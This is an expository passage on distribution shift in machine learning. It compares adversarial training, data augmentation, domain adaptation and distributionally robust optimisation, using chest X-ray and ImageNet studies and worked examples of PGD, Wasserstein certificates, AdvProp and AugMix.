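# Data augmentation, domain adaptation and distributionally robust optimisation compared with adversarial training under distribution shift

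## What distribution shift is and what each method assumes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it encounters in use. It is a common reason why models perform worse in use than in testing, for example when a hospital has a different scanner, a camera is placed over a different road, or users phrase their requests differently. One proposed defence is adversarial training, which exposes a model to small worst-case changes in its inputs. It was first developed to protect against deliberate attacks, and researchers disagree about how much it helps with shifts that nobody designed. The alternatives are data augmentation, domain adaptation, distributionally robust optimisation and ordinary training on broader data. Each method relies on an assumption about what will change between training and use.

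In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals. They used images from a third American hospital to choose between versions of the network, then tested the networks on images from a hospital in Spain. The American hospitals are the source, the distribution a model learns from, and the Spanish hospital is the target, where the model has to work. The simplest method pools the training images and adjusts the network to minimise its average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers. This is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in the literature.

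Zhang and colleagues scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. At the Spanish hospital, a network with ordinary training reached 0.697, while one trained on that hospital's own images reached 0.841. The researchers warn that a locally trained network can also exploit quirks of the local data, so the gap may slightly overstate the harm from distribution shift.

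Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, list differences between hospitals in detectors, exposure settings, positioning and image processing. They add that the Boston archive is weighted towards intensive-care patients, whose tubes and drains appear in the images. They trained a network to identify which of the four archives an X-ray came from, and it was almost never wrong. Disease rates also differ. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, 7.37% of the Boston images carried a pneumonia label, against 2.45% at Stanford, 1.28% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 4.90% in Spain.

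### Changes in inputs, in labels and in the relation between them

Write X for the input (the image), Y for the label (pneumonia or not), and Pₛ and Pₜ for probabilities in the source and the target. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, sort shifts by the part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) that changes. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays put:

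Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X), Pₛ(Y | X) = Pₜ(Y | X)

The Spanish hospital might see older patients, for example, while any given image would still receive the same diagnosis in either country. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, consider this the favourable case, because a predictor that is right in the source is also right in the target. However, a model too simple to fit everyone will have fitted the patients who are common in the source, so it may do worse in the target. Any model's predictions may also be unreliable on kinds of image that the source never contained, because no training data supports them.

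Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the appearance of each class stays the same:

Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y), Pₛ(X | Y) = Pₜ(X | Y)

Suppose a network trained at the NIH rate of 1.28% correctly gives an image a 20% chance of pneumonia for that hospital. At a hospital with the Spanish rate of 4.90% and no other differences, the same image would have about a 50% chance by Bayes' rule. If developers know the target's disease rate, for instance from an epidemiological study, they can easily correct for the difference by weighting each training example by pₜ(y)/pₛ(y), as Castro and colleagues explain.

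The relation itself can also change, which the literature calls concept shift:

Pₛ(Y | X) ≠ Pₜ(Y | X)

Two hospitals may use different grading scales, or senior radiologists may do the labelling at one and trainees at the other. The same image then gets different labels, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them. P(Y | X) can also change when the definition of the disease stays the same. In the pneumonia example above, it rises from 20% to 50% only because the disease rate differs. It therefore makes sense to keep "concept shift" for changes that a different disease rate cannot explain.

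New scanners don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Abdelsamea and colleagues mention them under both covariate shift and conditional shift, where P(X | Y) changes because a disease looks different on the new machine. Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's actual anatomy and use the term acquisition shift when P(X | Z) changes, meaning that the same anatomy produces a different image.

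Real shifts are usually mixtures. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network and fixed its decision thresholds at the NIH. It caught 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. Edema was more common in the Stanford test images, about 17% against 2%, but label shift alone can't explain the drop. If only the rate had changed, images of edema would have looked the same as before and the network would have caught the same share of them. The images or the labelling must also have changed. The NIH labels were mined automatically from written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford images. The network still ranked edema images well, with an AUROC above 0.82, so reporting only its ranking performance would have hidden the failure. *Automatic dataset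 shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) treats mixtures of prevalence and covariate shift as a separate category.

### New values and changed correlations

Another pair of terms is defined on features of the input instead of the whole input. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. For example, an aeroplane's colour does not determine whether it is an aeroplane, and neither does whether it is flying or parked. The paper assumes that the core features keep their meaning and that class frequencies stay the same, and examines what happens to the remaining features, z.

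Diversity shift means that values of z appear in one dataset and not in the other: photographs in training, say, and sketches in use. Correlation shift means that the values occur in both, but go with different labels. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, the two amounts are

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values that occur in both

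D_cor and D_div both lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives rare features little weight. Suppose a set of handwritten digits has two equally common classes and two equally common colours. Red goes with the first class 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, with the percentages reversed for green. Then D_cor is 0.8 and D_div is 0. If every test digit is instead blue, a colour absent from training, D_div is 1 and D_cor is 0.

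In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% did. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861 on that pool. A network could learn to do this because the images make the hospital easy to recognise, and one they trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from either one. Their pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana, where knowing the hospital did not help.

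To test the explanation, they drew cohorts of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network scored higher on patients from those two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

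The Indiana data presumably came from different machines as well, which would add some diversity shift. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) build a benchmark from such combinations of shifts in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. One of their real-world examples is iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which the camera locations are new and some animals are much rarer than others.

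Covariate shift connects the two vocabularies, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats it as a special case of diversity shift. But the older definition of covariate shift requires Pₛ(Y | X) and Pₜ(Y | X) to be equal, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that comparing them is ill-defined where source and target inputs do not overlap. If no American scanner ever produced a picture like the Spanish one, there is no source rate of pneumonia for that picture, so source data cannot test the assumption that the relation stayed the same.

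### What each method minimises, and what it needs

In the table, f is the model, ℓ is the loss and Eₛ is an average over the source. Each line gives the quantity that training minimises.

| Method | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Eₛ[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] |
| Adversarial training | Eₛ[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ] |
| Data augmentation | Eₛ[ average over transformations t of ℓ(f(t(x)), y) ] |
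| Domain adaptation | Eₛ[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + λ · distance(source features, target features) |
| Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) | max over distributions Q in a set U of the average of ℓ(f(x), y) under Q |

Ordinary training needs labelled source examples and nothing more. It comes with no guarantee for a target that differs from them.

Adversarial training needs a perturbation set. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual form, in which the developer picks a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, which limits that size. For every training image, the algorithm searches for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most, then updates the network on the altered image with its original label. Because the label stays the same,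 ε has to be small enough that no permitted change alters the true answer. The training deals directly only with changes within this budget.

In data augmentation, the developer supplies a list of transformations that leave the label true. Zhang and colleagues flipped their X-rays left to right, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and cropped them. Whether a transformation keeps the label true depends on the task. After a flip, the label "pneumonia" is still correct, but a label that names the affected lung would be wrong. If the label is an outline drawn on the image, the outline has to move with the image. Augmentation usually picks changes at random and averages over them, whereas adversarial training looks for the worst one.

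Domain adaptation needs data from the target, usually without labels. The version in the table penalises the network when source and target images produce different internal features; one common penalty measures the distance between the average features of the two sets. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to accuracy. Another version instead weights each source example by pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), so that patients typical of the target count for more. That works under covariate shift, provided the source contains such patients. Some adaptation methods train the network so that a second network cannot predict where an image came from. Abdelsamea and colleagues, like many others, also call this "adversarial training", but it is a separate technique with no perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues used no Spanish images in training, so they studied domain generalisation, which uses several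 sources and no data from the target.

DRO requires an uncertainty set U, the collection of distributions the developer wants to protect against. Group DRO builds U from labelled groups in the training data, such as hospitals, and includes every mixture of them. The average loss on a mixture cannot exceed the loss on its worst group, so group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group. A target distribution that is not a mixture of the training groups lies outside U. Xin and colleagues note that adversarial training is also a form of DRO, in which U contains the distributions reachable by moving each example slightly.

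### The test datasets and two measures of robustness

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from a few image datasets. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if researchers made it by altering existing images.

- ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, tests standard accuracy on images gathered in the same way as the training set.
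- ImageNetV2 tests whether that accuracy survives when researchers repeat the original collection procedure with new photographs.
- ImageNet-C tests synthetic shift, with noise, blur, simulated weather or compression artefacts added to ImageNet photographs.
- ImageNet-R tests whether a model recognises ImageNet objects in paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions.
- ObjectNet tests recognition of objects in unusual poses and varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
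- Waterbirds tests reliance on a spurious background: its makers pasted birds onto scenes so that waterbirds mostly appear over water in training, and the usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever pairing of bird and background the model handles worst.
- WILDS tests natural shift in ten real-world datasets, among them tumour images from different hospitals and satellite pictures from other regions and years.

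Measuring accuracy on a standard and a shifted test set is not enough to determine which of two models is more robust. Taori and colleagues, who evaluated 204 ImageNet models, give the example of a model A that goes from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and a model B that goes from 90% to 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Comparing raw accuracy favours B for being a better classifier in general, which has nothing to do with the shift.

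The drop has a fault of its own, because ordinary models of different quality lose different amounts. Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve β through the results of standard models, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that standard models at 80% typically reach 69% on the shifted data, and those at 90% typically reach 81%. Then A has an effective robustness of +6 points and B of −5. Two models on the curve at these accuracies would lose 11 and 9 points, so the second would rank higher by drop even though both have an effective robustness of zero. The measure depends on how well the curve describes standard models, and the curve may take a different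 form on another shift and may depend on the type of model.

A high ρ can also come from making a model worse. If an intervention lowers standard accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy slightly, ρ may go up while the model gets fewer images right everywhere. Relative robustness guards against this by comparing the altered model f′ with the model f it came from:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If A had been produced by applying a robustness method to B, its relative robustness would be −1 point, and a hospital working with the shifted data would have done slightly better to keep B. Taori and colleagues count an intervention as useful only if its effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive.

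## The case for adversarial training as protection against natural shift

Developers often can't collect data from the places where a model will be used. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, give the example of a robot's vision system. Every combination of robot, task, surroundings and camera is a different target, and developers may not learn which ones matter until the system is in use. Domain adaptation would need images from each target, and group DRO would need training data sorted into groups.

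The strongest claim for adversarial training under natural shift is that it needs only labelled data from a single source, a measure of how far an example has moved and a limit on that movement. As a worst-case method, it prepares the model for everything within the limit at once. It relies on the choice of distance measure instead of knowledge of the target, so its value depends on whether real shifts are small by that measure. Most of the experiments behind the claim date from 2017 to 2022.

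### Finding the worst change to an input

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the objective of adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner maximisation, over changes δ, is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation, over the network's weights, trains it to withstand the attack. They measure δ by the ∞-norm, the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may move by up to ε. No formula gives the worst δ for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

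1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows whether raising or lowering that pixel increases the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved by more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
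5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the resulting image with its original label.

Despite its name, the procedure climbs the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

Suppose a linear classifier with two inputs has weights (2, −1) and classifies an example correctly with a margin of 0.5, meaning its score is 0.5 on the right side of the boundary. The budget ε is 0.1 and the step size α is 0.04. The margin shrinks when the first input falls and the second rises, so each full step reduces it by 0.04 × (2 + 1) = 0.12, first to 0.38 and then to 0.26. A third full step would bring the total change in each input to 0.12, which exceeds the budget, so the projection limits the changes to −0.1 and +0.1. The final margin is 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2.

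In general, the worst change reduces a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random changes of the same size can reduce or increase the margin. If each input is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1, the margin changes by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 or +0.3, and the average change is zero.

The example also suggests why adversarial training might help with natural shifts. An attack can reduce the margin by 0.1 through the second input's weight. If that input typically adds only 0.05, using it raises the margin on clean data but lowers it under attack, so adversarial training would tend to drop it. A faint scanner texture spread over thousands of pixels could be a cue of this kind. Training with a small perturbation budget would not remove a strong spurious cue, such as a background that fills half the picture. Xin and colleagues similarly regard small perturbations as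 poorly suited to spurious backgrounds.

For deep networks, PGD might miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based methods won't find much worse changes, though it doesn't rule out isolated ones that such methods miss. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) against the strongest attacks they tested.

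### From worst-case inputs to worst-case distributions

Protection against altered pixels may seem irrelevant to a new hospital. The best theoretical reply is that adversarial training already minimises a worst case over whole distributions. Let U_ε contain every distribution that results from moving each source example by at most ε and leaving its label alone. Take any Q in this set. Each moved example has a loss no higher than the maximum within its budget, so the average loss under Q cannot exceed the adversarial training loss. Moving every example to its own worst point produces a distribution that is also in U_ε and reaches that value exactly. Therefore

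max over Q in U_ε of E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] = Eₛ[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The right-hand side is the adversarial training objective, and the left-hand side is DRO with U_ε as its uncertainty set. Unlike DRO by reweighting, which only changes how much existing examples count, this version includes inputs that never occurred in the source.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, relax the rule that every example has the same limit. They measure the move from an input x to x′ by c(x′, x), which is typically the squared distance and is infinite if the label changes. The transport (or Wasserstein) distance W(Q, Pₛ) is the lowest average value of c needed to turn the source distribution Pₛ into Q. Their uncertainty set contains every Q with W(Q, Pₛ) ≤ ρ. Because ρ limits an average, some examples can move far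 if others move little or not at all. For two images, with squared distance and ρ = 0.01, both can move by 0.1, or one can move by about 0.14 while the other does not move.

Solving this problem directly for a deep network is intractable, so Sinha and colleagues charge a price γ for movement instead of fixing a limit. They minimise the average of

φ_γ(x, y) = max over x′ of { ℓ(f(x′), y) − γ · c(x′, x) }

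A large γ keeps the changes small. In the linear example, suppose the loss is minus the margin and the penalty is γ times the squared distance, with γ = 10. The best attack then moves the inputs by −0.1 and +0.05, which cuts the margin from 0.5 to 0.25. It moves the first input twice as far as the second because the first has twice the weight, whereas the ∞-norm attack moved both by the same amount.

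The penalty also makes the search easier. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the expression in braces has a single peak, which gradient steps reliably find. The common ReLU activation has a kink at zero, which breaks the smoothness condition, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

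### What the certificate covers

The penalised form also gives an upper bound on the loss under shift. For any Q within distance ρ, the average loss equals the average of the loss minus γ times the movement cost, plus γ times that cost. The first part is at most the average of φ_γ, and the second is at most γρ. Sinha and colleagues add a term r_n for the error from seeing only n training examples. They prove that, with high probability,

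max over W(Q, Pₛ) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ≤ γρ + (average of φ_γ over the training examples) + r_n

The bound holds for every ρ and γ and for every setting of the network's weights, provided the loss has an upper limit. A developer can therefore train a model first and choose ρ afterwards. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the amount by which the attack moves the training data.

Sinha and colleagues say that r_n may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. They also give a version of the bound for a fixed test set, without this term. Both versions require the true maximum in φ_γ. On MNIST, their chosen penalty γ guaranteed a single peak for 98% of the training images. With a smaller penalty, the search may miss the maximum, and the computed value could then be too low to be a valid bound.

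The certificate covers an average loss, so it guarantees nothing about any single patient. A hospital also can't tell which value of ρ applies without knowing how far its images are from the training data, and the certificate doesn't provide that distance. Since changing a label has infinite cost, any target with a different disease rate lies outside the set, however large ρ is. The Spanish hospital and the NIH have different pneumonia rates, so by this measure they would be infinitely far apart even if their scanners were identical.

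A change in how doctors assign labels is also a problem. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, consider hospitals with different diagnostic criteria, where the hospital itself affects the label. They aim for a low average loss over new hospitals, unlike worst-case methods such as that of Sinha and colleagues. Their model gives each training hospital a random offset, estimates how much the offsets vary, and averages over that variation when it predicts for a new hospital. This requires data from several hospitals and a record of which hospital each image came from, so it loses the advantage of needing only one source.

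Sinha and colleagues did run one test with a change other than an attack. They trained a simulated agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. In the robust version, training shifted the outcomes of the agent's actions towards worse states, at a price for each shift. They then altered the physics, and ended each run at 400 steps if the pole was still up:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, average steps | Robust agent, average steps |
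|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents also reached 400 steps in three easier environments. The gains in the three hard environments are large for an agent trained only in the original one. But the simulation describes the pole by its angle and speed, and all three hard changes make the pole less stable, so training towards worse states prepares the agent well for them. Images from a new hospital don't differ from the training images in a direction that is so obviously worse.

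### Measuring distance in features

Volpi and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the certificate paper, changed the measure of distance. Adding colour to a grey digit changes many pixel values but leaves the digit the same. They therefore penalise movement in the network's last hidden layer, where images with similar meaning tend to lie close together. An altered image may look very different from the original as long as the network represents the two similarly.

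Training alternates between fitting the network to the current data and adding altered images to the dataset. To make these images, the algorithm changes a sample of existing ones to raise the loss minus γ times the squared feature distance, and gives them their original labels. PGD training replaces its altered images at every update, whereas this method keeps them, hence the name adversarial data augmentation.

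Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections. For every value of γ they tried, accuracy rose on SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (digits blended with coloured backgrounds) and SYN (computer-generated digits). It fell on USPS, a set of digits from postal mail. They explain that USPS closely resembles MNIST, while a worst-case method prioritises images further from the training data. Only SVHN and USPS consist of unmodified real images, so the results for natural shift are one gain and one loss. Accuracy on the unseen collections was also higher when distance was measured in features rather than pixels.

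In a second test, models had to label every pixel of computer-rendered street scenes as road, car and so on. They were trained on scenes from one place and one season, time of day or type of weather, and tested elsewhere. The method did better than ordinary training in most cases, and its advantage was always statistically significant when the training scenes were at night. Ordinary models trained on night scenes had become strongly biased towards darkness.

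The right γ depends on how far the target is from the training data, which nobody knows in advance. For the digits, Volpi and colleagues trained seven models with different values of γ and used whichever was most confident about each image. This raised accuracy further in several tests, though again not on USPS. They had no equally simple rule for the street scenes.

### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed images

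Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which could cancel any benefit under shift. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) found that EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized network, reached 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training and 78.2% when trained only on adversarial images. They attribute the loss to a mismatch between clean and adversarial images. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features by their mean and variance within each training batch. If the two kinds of image have different statistics, a batch that mixes them has a mean and variance that fit neither.

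Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean batches and an auxiliary set for their perturbed copies. All other weights are shared, and training minimises the sum of the clean and perturbed losses. The developer discards the auxiliary layers after training, so the finished network needs no extra computation to run. Xie and colleagues use the perturbed images as additional training data to improve recognition rather than resistance to attacks.

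They tested the larger EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and three harder test sets. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs selected because they are difficult, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each image while keeping its shapes. The ImageNet-C figure is an error score, so lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary training | AdvProp | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.2% | 0.7 |
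| ImageNet-C, corruption error | 59.4% | 52.9% | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 44.7% | 7.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 26.6% | 4.8 |

ImageNet-A is the only natural shift among the three harder sets, and AdvProp's gain looks largest there, but much of that gain may reflect a better classifier. Between B3 and B7, both with ordinary training, accuracy rises by 2.8 points on ImageNet and by 19.8 points on ImageNet-A. On a line through those two networks, a gain of 0.7 points on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of about 5 points on ImageNet-A, which leaves about 2 points of AdvProp's gain as effective robustness. The same calculation gives an expected gain of only about 1 point on each of ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, far less than AdvProp delivered. Two networks are too few to fit a reliable line, but the comparison suggests that AdvProp adds more robustness to synthetic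 shift than to natural shift.

The gain under natural shift also varied with the network. On ImageNet-A it was 5.0 points for EfficientNet-B5 and 0.1 for B3. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) gives somewhat broader support, reporting that a re-implementation of AdvProp on ResNet-50, an older and widely used network, gained 0.8 points on ImageNet and 6.0 on ImageNet-R.

Researchers have also adapted adversarial training to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One variant perturbs the image at several scales, so it can change whole regions together as well as single pixels. Another converts the image into discrete codes and uses them to perturb it.

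### One perturbation for a whole domain

Xin and colleagues argue that a separate perturbation for every image misses what the images of a domain have in common. For example, photographs of animals on grass share a green background, while the animals differ in shape and position. Their domain-wise adversarial training (DAT, an abbreviation also used for an unrelated language-model method) therefore learns one perturbation per domain. At each update, the algorithm takes a batch from one domain, moves that domain's perturbation one step to raise the batch's average loss, and projects it back into the budget. It then adds this perturbation to every image in the batch and trains on the result.

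For small budgets, the difference comes down to the order of two operations. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to an image. Approximately,

per-image training minimises: average loss + ε · average of ‖g‖

domain-wise training minimises: average loss + ε · ‖average of g‖, computed within each domain

If two images have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each gradient has length 1, but their average is zero. Sensitivities that differ from image to image cancel out in this way, so domain-wise training mostly penalises sensitivity to what the whole domain shares, which Xin and colleagues expect to be the background.

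They compared the method with ordinary training and earlier adversarial methods on four benchmarks. Coloured MNIST and NICO mainly test correlation shift; the spurious feature is digit colour in Coloured MNIST and object surroundings in NICO. PACS and Terra Incognita mainly test diversity shift, with new artistic styles in PACS and new wildlife-camera locations in Terra Incognita. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

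| Training method | Coloured MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, per image | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Sinha and colleagues | 57.9 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 26.1 |
| Volpi and colleagues | 56.3 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 41.2 |
| Domain-wise adversarial | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

Domain-wise training scores higher than ordinary training on all four datasets, but the gain is large only on Coloured MNIST, where the colours are artificial. The gain on PACS is half a point, and the differences on NICO and Terra Incognita are smaller than the reported margins of error. The methods of Sinha and Volpi and their colleagues score below ordinary training on every dataset in the table, an early sign that gains on digits and simulations often fail to carry over to other data.

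Xin and colleagues also tested their explanation that the perturbation removes the background. They trained on ImageNet objects pasted onto backgrounds typical of their class and tested on objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.6%, a gain of about 30 of the 4,185 test images, which is weak support for the explanation.

The method also needs domain labels, so it loses part of the appeal of worst-case training. With a single source, it applies one perturbation to the entire dataset. Xin and colleagues trained this version on MNIST and tested it on the same four digit collections as Volpi and colleagues. Average accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 49.3% for ordinary training. This time USPS improved too, from 76.9% to 81.3%, although the figures for ordinary training come from another paper. On the four benchmarks in the table, the single-source version beat ordinary training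 by at most 1.2 points, again within the margins of error.

### Transfer to new tasks after fine-tuning

Another argument is that adversarial training can teach a network features that transfer better to new tasks than those from ordinary training. Salman and colleagues reported this result for ImageNet models in 2020, and Xin and colleagues cite it in support of their own approach. To transfer the features, developers fine-tune the trained network, which means they continue training it on labelled data from the new task. Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues (2022), in *DAFT*, attribute such gains to more robust features, which the final layers can learn to combine for the new task. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe a related hypothesis that the internal representations of robust networks are closer to human intuition, but treat it as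 unconfirmed.

Fine-tuning uses labelled target data, so better transfer doesn't show that a model will perform well on a target it has never seen. Ordinary networks can also contain useful features that their final layer doesn't use well. Nasery and colleagues found that an ordinary network reached about 50% on wildlife photographs from new camera locations in the iWildCam dataset. It reached 67.1% when they retrained only its last layer on a mixture of old and new locations.

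They examined the features directly with pictures of shoes and tops on coloured backgrounds. Colour almost always gave away the class in training and was useless in the test. They counted how many of the network's 32 features followed shape:

| Training | Features that follow shape | Accuracy, colours as in training | Accuracy, colours uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 99.9% | 60% |
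| Adversarial, whole network | 8 | 98.3% | 58% |
| Ordinary, then adversarial for the last layer only | 2 | 99.5% | 64% |

Adversarial training produced more shape features, as the argument from transfer would predict, but accuracy under shift fell slightly. Nasery and colleagues suggest that these features tracked shape less closely than the ordinary network's two shape features, with an average correlation of about 0.75 compared with 0.8. Training only the last layer adversarially kept the better features and gave them more weight.

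Their full method uses a large network trained in this way to teach a smaller one. On five image benchmarks with several domains each, a ResNet-50 student was on average 4 points more accurate than the same network with ordinary training. Part of that gain may come from the larger teacher, though the method also beat teaching without the adversarial step. Adversarial training of the whole network brought no substantial improvement on the larger of these datasets.

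## The case for data augmentation

Data augmentation prepares a model only for the changes that a developer lists, but these can be larger than the changes in adversarial training, which prepares a model for any change within a small budget. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn pixels along a sharp edge from black to white. An adversarial budget of 4/255, a common choice for ImageNet, limits the change in each pixel to about 1.6% of the range from black to white, so adversarial training never produces the shifted photograph.

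Augmentation can help under distribution shift in two ways. It can widen the range of inputs, which addresses diversity shift. For example, a network trained on tilted copies of upright X-rays is better prepared for patients who lie at an angle. Augmentation can also break a correlation by varying a spurious feature independently of the label. Suppose red digits belong to the first class 90% of the time, as in the earlier example of correlation shift. If the developer recolours every digit at random, the figure falls to 50% and colour no longer helps to predict the class. Recolouring only half of the digits lowers it to 70%, so colour is still useful to the network. Rotating the digits would not affect the correlation.

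### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed an augmentation method for corruptions that the developer has not seen. Networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on, so the method needs variety. Applying many operations in a row provides variety but can leave an image unrecognisable. AugMix instead blends the results of several short chains:

1. Pick an operation at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and give it a random strength.
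2. Apply one to three such operations in a row to the original image. Do this three times, which gives three differently altered images c₁, c₂ and c₃.
3. Draw random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and average the images pixel by pixel: x_aug = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 and blend the result with the original image x: x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to get a second altered version.

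The network then makes a prediction for all three versions. Write p for its predicted probabilities on the original, and p₁ and p₂ for those on the altered versions. Training minimises

ℓ(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂)

JS(p; p₁; p₂) = ⅓ [ KL(p ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) ], with M = (p + p₁ + p₂)/3

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the average KL divergence of the three predictions from their mean, M. Suppose a network gives a 90% chance of pneumonia for an X-ray and for its first altered version, but 30% for the second. M is then 70%, and JS is about 0.19. JS would be zero if all three predictions were the same. The label y appears only in the first term, with the original image, so the second term penalises differences between the predictions whatever the label.

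Hendrycks and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images. These are the average error rates in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 |

Adversarial training slightly reduced the error on corrupted images but tripled it on clean ones, whereas AugMix improved both. On one of the four networks, random chains of operations alone cut the error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it further to 11.2%.

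### What other augmentation methods vary

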